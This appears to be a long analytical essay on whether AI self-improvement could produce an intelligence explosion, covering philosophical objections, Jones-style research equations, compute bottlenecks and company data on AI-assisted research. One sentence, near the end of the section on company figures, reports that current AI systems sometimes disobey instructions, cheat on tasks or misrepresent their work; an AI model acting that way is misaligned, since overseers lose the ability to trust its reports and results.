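We can get more research from the same machine by copying it or running it faster. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but argues that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

A speed explosion could begin if computers doubled in speed every two years and machines as capable as people took over the research. Once the machines ran twice as fast, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but computers might become enormously fast first.

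Running faster need not make machines more intelligent. Hutter points out that if a simulated world and everyone in it ran twice as fast, its inhabitants would notice no difference. If only the machine speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and so make better decisions, but it receives less new information for every hour of thought. A planning system that thinks a million times faster than a person would still have to wait until Monday for the weekend's sales figures.

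Walsh's related objection, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the fast-thinking dog, is that speeding up a dog's brain only gives you a dog that thinks faster. The review replies that AI might also have better ways of representing problems, and so think better than people as well as faster. It adds that a brain emulation weakens the objection, presumably because the mind running faster would be human. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. This is a good answer for work that consists only of thinking, but the Manhattan Project also had to produce uranium and plutonium and test a bomb, which would take longer than a second however fast the being thought.

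Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. It does in noughts and crosses, where nobody can play better than a perfect strategy. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer could find it in practice. Some business problems also have a best possible solution. If a firm has three vans and a dozen fixed stops, even a superintelligence can't improve on the shortest set of routes.

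The real world is much richer than chess, and Hutter sees no good reason to think that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. He finds it plausible that machines could be much more intelligent than people, but unclear whether the result would count as an "intelligence explosion". He also thinks an explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. If he is right, a machine is unlikely to become superintelligent by rewriting its own code on the hardware it already has.

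### Intelligence without a definition

These disputes are hard to settle partly because people disagree about what is supposed to grow. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complains that Chalmers hasn't properly defined the terms his argument depends on, above all intelligence. The proportionality thesis has no clear meaning unless "10% more intelligent" has one.

Chalmers answers this objection by restating the argument without the word "intelligence", using only particular abilities that can be compared between systems. The restated argument needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better programmers. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. This version is better because people can test machines at programming, but it adds the condition that the self-amplifying ability be connected to the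 abilities people care about.

Hutter and a colleague defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave this a mathematical form that assigns every agent a number. The measure has a maximum, which belongs to an ideal agent that no real computer could run. A definition this precise can answer Pigliucci, but it also creates a problem for proponents of an intelligence explosion. Taken at face value, Hutter says, the maximum would make an explosion impossible, although the gap between people and that maximum might still be vast.

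The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea that intelligence is a general ability that could explode. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain works with a body, an environment and a culture, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive long. In his view, most of what we call human intelligence lies outside any one brain, in language, tools, books and institutions. No individual has designed anything smarter than themselves, and AI has come from a civilization working over generations. He concluded that a better brain alone would soon be limited by its surroundings.

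Chollet is surely right that a clever machine with no data, instruments or colleagues would achieve little. But language models learn from an enormous part of what civilization has written, and developers can connect many copies to tools and to one another. Whether a large group of them would be much smarter than its members is uncertain. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear general link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the result is. Chollet's essay is therefore a strong argument against superintelligence arising from a lone program in a basement, but a weaker one against it arising in a laboratory that uses thousands of AI systems and keeps supplying them with chips and experimental results.

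### The version that survives

Defenders of the singularity have narrowed their claims in response to such criticism. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but still finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of language models and similar systems enough to matter for safety. *rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and finds the objections to the weak version much less compelling, though Davidson and his co-author also defend the strong version.

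The philosophical arguments support the weak version. Human-level AI is possible on any reasonable reading of the evidence about brains. If people build it by machine learning, they can probably push it somewhat further, and systems that do AI research could then speed up progress for a while. Unlike the weak version, the strong version requires something like the proportionality thesis to hold over dozens of generations, and Thorstad is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has shown that it does. But his objections don't refute the strong version, because the outcome depends on rates of growth that philosophers can't work out by reasoning alone.

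Even a strong intelligence explosion would leave gaps in what a machine could do for a firm. Chalmers warns that an explosion in one ability spreads only to abilities connected with it, and he suspects that wisdom may be less closely connected with intelligence than calculation is. A system could become superhuman at writing AI software and still be mediocre at judging whether a town needs another furniture shop. Chalmers expects a machine that designs brilliantly to be better at building machines with the missing abilities, but someone would first have to notice which abilities were missing.

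## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Economists have long studied how fast research gets harder and how fast the supply of research grows in ordinary industries, and several groups have recently applied their equations to AI. The equations can't settle what will happen, but they show which quantities researchers would have to measure.

### An equation for new ideas

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research labour. Then:

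Rate at which A grows = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many people would make progress twice as fast. Jones allowed for lower values because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. With λ at 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

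The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. If β were zero, a fixed workforce would improve technology by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A takes the same workforce about 1.3 times as long as the one before.

So if β is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, progress always slows down. Jones argued that growth was steady in the past because better technology allowed the population to grow, and a larger population supplied more researchers.

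### When AI does the research

AI could do the job that population growth does in Jones's account. Suppose AI systems carry out all the research, and let A now stand for their software efficiency, the amount of research work they get from a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, then L = C × A. When better software doubles A, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

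Rate at which A grows = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate. If computing power stays fixed, this rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It therefore rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which it calls the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

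Doubling the research labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. After one doubling of labour, efficiency can therefore double r = λ/β times before growth drops back to its old rate. If r is 1.5, one doubling of labour yields one and a half doublings of efficiency. Efficiency now supplies the labour, so the next round starts with more labour than it needs to keep up the pace. If r is 0.8, each round starts with less labour than it needs, and growth slows.

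The table shows three cases with λ at 0.6, assuming that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 87% | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% | 15 months | 8.3 years |

In these models, progress that "fades" slows down but can still bring enormous change. In the bottom row, software goes through ten doublings, which make it about a thousand times as efficient, in little more than eight years. Acceleration can also be very mild. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.04, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take almost 99% as long as the last, and nobody would notice the acceleration for years. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on r, but how quickly the doubling time changes depends on the difference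 between λ and β.

The philosopher Toby Ord also uses the letter r in his work on these models, but for the exponent 1+λ−β. In the top row of the table, his r would be 1.2, while the ratio is 1.5. One is above 1 exactly when the other is, but their values aren't otherwise comparable.

This model treats better AI as more AI labour. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result a labour explosion, since the systems get cheaper to run without necessarily getting cleverer. He thinks the model may be useful as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on its own intelligence. Chan and colleagues consider software that makes AI more capable for the same training cost. They get the same equation only by assuming that a given gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable. They also expect r to drop below 1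 eventually, because computing has physical limits. The estimates of r they cite for AI research are currently mostly above 1, but uncertain enough that r could be lower than 1.

### Acceleration without outside help

The ratio r applies when AI does all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for a condition that also applies while people still do some of the research. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Laboratories have been rapidly adding staff and chips, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

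Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In their basic model, better software affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the remaining ideas are to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with the research. The size of the second effect is the elasticity of AI capability with respect to software efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of new ideas with respect to AI capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects add up to more than 1.

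In Jones's equation with AI labour, the direct effect is 1−β and the effect through AI is λ. Their sum exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, which is the same condition as before. But now the link from efficiency to AI capability, or from capability to discovery, can be weak. Suppose β is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 1% more capable, but this raises the rate of discovery by only 0.3% because people still do most of the work. The total is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so progress fades. If AI takes over more of the research and the 0.3 rises to 0.5, the total becomes 1.1 and progress speeds up.

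Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that it may not follow if ideas get harder to find or some part of the loop gets stuck. With r at 0.8, self-improvement would fade even under full automation. The example above also shows that acceleration could begin before automation is complete. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

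### Faster than any exponential

If r stayed at 1.5 forever, each doubling in the top row of the table would take 87% as long as the last, and infinitely many would fit into just under four years. The equation would give infinite efficiency at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this literally. People in the field expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, though possibly after AI has improved by many orders of magnitude.

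Ord argues that the infinity comes partly from the form of the equation. Jones raises A to a fixed power, and any total power above 1 leads to a singularity. Other equations give growth that eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The doubling times then shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite at any date. Ord found that Kurzweil had already preferred this form to those that lead to a singularity, because Kurzweil couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

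The test for a singularity is whether the time taken by each small gain, added up over the entire course of improvement, comes to a finite total. That total includes gains nobody has observed, so a few years of good data showing acceleration or a slowdown are only limited evidence of where self-improvement leads.

Ord concedes that if improvement were continuous, this in-between growth would require a rather special equation. Such growth becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

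### The time round the loop

An AI system can help design its successor today, but the successor can't help until developers have trained it. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. He compares the loop to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they stand 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. A smooth curve is a good approximation for steps that short, but the steps in AI development may last months or years.

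If the generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity, however large the gains become, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. By Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if both the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period and the gains add up without limit.

He shows how sharp this is with two imaginary systems. In the first, generation times shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the cycle number, and the system never reaches a singularity even though each cycle multiplies its ability A by 2^A. In the second, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the system does reach a singularity even though each cycle adds only 1/n to its ability.

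The distinction may matter little in practice. Suppose that each system starts with an ability of 1 and that its first cycle takes a year. After just over two years, the system that never becomes infinite has an ability with more than 600 digits. The system with the singularity takes about a century to reach it, and after fifty years has gained fewer than 70 points. How far AI will get in the next ten years matters much more to a firm than whether the curve has a vertical asymptote.

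A more natural example comes from Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data. In Ord's simplified version, computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in half a year and so on, with infinitely many doublings by the end of year four. Hutter's speed explosion follows the same series.

In the original, slower version, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the price of computing would halve every four years if the research community stayed at its human size, and that a fixed sum each year would buy machines to join it. If one year's spending could buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists at the starting price, his equations reached infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of that budget, they took between 21 and 22 years. The delay was less than fivefold because falling prices made up for much of the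 smaller budget. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had already required a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

Suppose that in Ord's version no cycle can take less than three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and the fifth takes another three months. At the end of year four, when the computers in the original example reach infinite speed, these are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, or increases sixteenfold a year. The doublings no longer get faster, but they come eight times as often as at the start.

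The minimum has this effect because each cycle brings only one doubling. If successive cycles brought twofold, then fourfold, then sixteenfold gains, progress would keep accelerating on a three-month cycle, though it would never become infinite.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. A successor to today's machines for printing chips could take decades to design, and a better way of training models takes months. A model can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes AI good at research, so a loop that improves only the scaffold should soon stop producing gains.

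In Ord's sketch of what might follow, AI progress starts at its human-driven pace and accelerates as machines shorten the cycle. It then settles into much faster exponential growth as the cycle nears its minimum length, and finally levels off. That limit might be far below perfect intelligence, for instance at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. Ord doesn't find this especially reassuring, since AI that only made research ten times faster would produce a decade's progress every year.

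### What holds research back

The simple equation leaves out everything researchers need besides time to think, such as computing power for experiments. If a laboratory's chips can run a hundred large tests a month, a million AI researchers can choose those tests more carefully but can't run more of them. Extra labour then adds less and less, as if λ were shrinking, and r shrinks with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

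Better software doesn't automatically solve this problem. Chan and colleagues note that it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same factor. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues don't know whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at it.

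A shortage of training compute could also make good ideas useless for a while, because some methods help large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 has no effect unless compute also increases. They add that developers may have found such methods because they expected more chips every year. If developers stopped getting more chips, they might look for different methods.

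The need for data can slow AI progress in some subjects while others advance. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AI research is often similar, because an agent can change a training program and quickly measure whether it runs faster. Biology often needs slower and more expensive tests.

AI may be unable to do other research tasks at all. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He replaces the equation's single pool of labour with a range of tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which people must do.

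The bottlenecks Thorstad describes limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI can do 90% of research tasks, all the human researchers move to the other 10%, and extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another, then unlimited AI labour raises research output at most tenfold. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the limit is a hundredfold. The limits are higher when tasks can partly replace one another, as Tadepalli assumes. So research can keep accelerating without ever being fully automatic, provided the share of tasks that need humans shrinks fast enough.

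Wider ability isn't enough, though. If the number of chips is fixed and each does no more work than before, spreading them over more tasks leaves less computing power for each. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions instead of one. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour and the limit set by the human tasks must both more than double. This is a serious correction to the simple model, because a few tasks that only people can do could hold up a laboratory's progress even if its software efficiency were improving at an explosive rate.

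Training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of AI can follow another. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can help.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of its own training than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

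Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI halves the computing power that process uses, the total drops from 100 units to 75, so training becomes a third more efficient. The next halving brings the total to 62.5, a gain of 20%, and the one after that gives only 11%. The total can never fall below 50 however much AI improves this process, so progress stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other one.

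A process can also be close to its limit from the start. If software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, researchers can at most double that. Methods without such an obvious limit have already improved by orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where testing an improvement takes few resources, as when it makes a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where testing takes many. The laboratory's figures could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration during a spurt, so someone would have to look at which parts of the work were improving to find out whether the acceleration would last.

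### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even lasting acceleration might do little for a firm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the condition for software progress to accelerate doesn't include the broad ones. In principle, AI could improve itself faster and faster while its usefulness to the rest of the economy grew slowly.

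The effect on the economy depends on how much each software improvement adds to AI's broad capabilities, and whether that amount shrinks. If each doubling of efficiency takes 87% as long as the last but adds only half as much to an AI system's skill at running a warehouse, that skill will improve more and more slowly while AI research speeds up. This could happen if good warehouse decisions depend on data that faster software can't supply, such as another year's sales figures.

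Ord gives a related warning about measuring progress. Engineers often describe reliability by how long a system runs between failures. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails about once in ten tasks, one at 99% fails once in a hundred, and one at 99.9% fails once in a thousand. As accuracy approaches 100%, the gap between failures goes to infinity, and a graph of it would look like a singularity, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord thinks the time horizon is somewhat similar, so even an infinite one would show only that a system is perfectly reliable on the kind of work tested.

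Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division between narrow and broad is a simplification. Programming counts as both, because AI laboratories and other companies all need it. A system built to do well on narrow tests might also discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning on the job, which would help with warehouse work as much as with software.

Revenue can also speed up AI progress. When AI becomes more useful, its makers earn more and can buy more chips and data, which makes the next systems better. This loop is slower than the software loop, but it could keep AI progress accelerating even where software improvements alone would fade. It depends on customers finding AI worth paying for, so a laboratory whose systems improved only at AI research would benefit much less.

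## How strongly does AI now speed up AI research?

If AI did all AI research, progress would keep speeding up for as long as r, the returns to research effort, stayed above 1. AI now does only part of the work, so researchers also want to estimate how close today's laboratories are to self-sustaining acceleration. Estimating either r or this closeness requires data that AI companies mostly keep private. Researchers have filled the gaps with counts of published papers, surveys of staff and some openly acknowledged guesses.

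### Estimating r from published papers

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose semiconductor figures Thorstad used, reported in 2020 that agriculture and drug development, like chipmaking, needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of US researchers took seventy years to grow a hundredfold, while a fully automated AI workforce could grow that much in months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains.

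Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They compared growth in the number of papers in each field, a stand-in for research effort, with existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown.

Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The ranges they think have a 90% chance of containing the true value are very wide. The range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which starts just above the threshold of 1. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

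Counting papers also misses research that one field borrows from another. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that r would be higher if they could count all the outside research, because effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Chan and colleagues argue that r might be lower, because companies were rapidly adding chips during the same years and some of the apparent gains from better software may have depended on those chips.

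### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They then calculated how fast software efficiency would improve after full automation if nothing else held progress back. It now doubles about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

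The estimate of a year and a half depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope only that the ratio of λ to β is about right, but the rate of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays the same and λ is 0.6, as in the table of doubling times above, reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years.

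Chan and colleagues also estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and in one test models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily output by the tokens needed for one day's work gives the equivalent of twenty million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also leaves open how much useful work there would be for that many researchers.

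### Running out of experiments

Twenty million researchers would need chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing power and a third to people. If companies spend sensibly, these shares roughly match how much each input contributes. Doubling the researchers without adding chips would then raise research effort by only about 26%. Every estimate of r would shrink to a third, taking the range from 1.2–1.9 down to about 0.4–0.6, and self-improvement would fade.

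They also used OpenAI's staff and computing power, instead of papers, to measure research effort. The resulting estimate of r was just under 1 even before the correction.

The correction still assumes that extra researchers can make up for some of the missing chips. If they can't, even a high r doesn't help. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a case in between. Under one formula that economists use for inputs that partly replace each other, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. This would rule out an endless explosion, but a laboratory at that limit would still make a decade's progress in four months. Epoch AI, a research institute that Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of how far thinking can replace experiments.

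In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other in AI research. They looked at whether laboratories switch to whichever becomes cheaper. The two looked like substitutes if small experiments are good enough, but like very strong complements if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. In that second case, more of one is of little use without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

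Hans Gundlach and colleagues published evidence in the same year that small experiments may not be enough. They estimated that better algorithms made the main stage of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, also brings much larger gains at high training compute than at low. A laboratory that tested new methods only in small runs would probably underrate some of its best ideas.

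### A threshold for today's laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a better AI system would have to add to research for acceleration to sustain itself in today's laboratories, which still rely on people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score.

Software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1% more effort seems to raise efficiency by about 1%. Among past models, each extra point on the index went with about 15% more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in software efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, so an extra point therefore takes about 15% more research effort. If that point then makes research more than 15% more productive, progress accelerates without outside help.

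They compare two of Anthropic's models to see where laboratories stand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a compounding gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To meet the threshold, the 16-point increase would have had to make research about nine times as productive.

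Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it with newer systems. The group includes senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who should know a good deal about this. But they cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for this conclusion, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### How firm are the 15% and the 9%?

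Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and small changes to its inputs can reverse the result. They assume that software efficiency triples every year. The estimates they collect for the largest models show yearly gains ranging from 2.5-fold in the main stage of training to tenfold in the whole process. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort still triples each year and everything else stays the same.

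| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Efficiency gained from 1% more effort | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8% | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1% | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1% | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1% | 7% |

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, a gain of 9% a point would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, in which case the gain needed would be larger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. No laboratory publishes what fraction of its research budget it spends on running AI, so outsiders can't tell how much difference this makes.

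The link between compute and the index is better measured, but it assumes that better software and more compute are interchangeable. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues call that into question, because the two are not interchangeable if new algorithms help large models more than small ones.

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work. Anthropic also published it with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't quite match the 16 points to Opus 4.8. It also covers only the tasks people do, which are just part of research. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as OpenAI's budget suggests, making everyone four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6 times. That is 3% a point, a fifth of what the threshold requires.

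In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam is about as pessimistic, though he is a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points made research only 20% more productive and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth about 16%, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising. The same survey answer is therefore consistent with a loop at a fifth of the strength it needs and with one that has just become strong enough. They conclude that the loop is still too weak but getting stronger, which is a sensible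 reading of poor data and could be wrong in either direction.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development takes direct evidence from inside the companies, because public benchmarks can't show it. The company's best-known figure is the share of its approved code that AI wrote, which rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This figure measures the volume of code, so it goes up if Claude writes long tests that nobody had bothered to write before, even if the next model arrives no sooner. Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though its staff put their own productivity gain at half that.

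A newer index measures the share of all research and development that Claude "leads", meaning work it completes by itself under only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes the figure hard for outsiders to trust fully. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the remaining 74% no faster than before, research would be only 35% faster. Claude helps with the remaining work too, so the real gain could be larger, but the index doesn't measure that gain.

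Anthropic has also compared how well Claude and human researchers choose the next step in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. These choices require judgement, which many people expect AI to learn last. However, choosing a better next step is a much smaller task than planning a year's research.

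OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. According to Willison (2026), it describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which spread rapidly there that year. OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set the research priorities. The label refers only to task length and supervision, so a company could have such an intern without its models improving any faster.

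Chan and colleagues also write that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. One AI system produced a paper that passed peer review, but at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference.

### Trials and agents at work

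Trials that randomly assign when people may use AI measure the speed-up more reliably. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran one in 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, a much smaller gain than the fourfold one from Anthropic's staff. The tools improved a lot between the trial and the survey, so both results could be right, but the survey can't show how much people overestimate the help they get.

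METR has also measured how much agents achieve on a real optimization problem as their budget grows. Contributors to a public project compete to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. METR interviewed some of them and estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. An agent found its first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to an apple-picker who quickly strips the low branches and then finds very little. This result comes from a single run on a single problem, and a more capable model might find further improvements.

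Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. Naam finds that they get through a set of problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. On hard problems, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He concedes that there are fewer experiments than he would like, but if the pattern holds more widely, huge numbers of AI agents doing research would contribute much less than you would expect from their number.

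The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives practical reasons for this. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he describes a researcher who gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people get more out of thirty or forty, but few could think up three or four hundred useful tasks every day. Copies of one model also tend to try similar solutions. He adds that agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance. During his doctorate, enthusiasts expected "AutoML", the automatic search for better model designs, to transform the field, but it never changed his job. He expects AI to become central to AI research, but he thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

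The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that he thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, where great persistence turns up many easy gains. The NanoGPT result partly supports this, since the agent found easy gains but then ran out. No experiment has yet tested whether AI research as a whole has far more of them than one small training program.

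### METR's report on Anthropic

The newest evidence is a METR report on Anthropic's internal progress, based on data that outsiders can't see. The report uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which shows progress accelerating in late 2025. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR, which rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

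Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. He concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But a doubled pace alone wouldn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

It would still be a large effect. Suppose that better software and more compute each accounted for half of the old pace of progress, that the pace has since doubled, and that AI caused 80% of the increase by improving software. Software progress would then be about 2.6 times as fast as before. This is well above the 1.6-fold gain in research effort that results from discounting the staff survey, so the pessimistic version of the calibration would be too pessimistic. But this estimate assumes a doubling that Anthropic describes only as possible and an 80% share that METR calls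 a guess.

Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Epoch dates the start of a faster trend in its index to early 2024, about a year before Claude Code existed. Writing before METR's report, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending by the laboratories.

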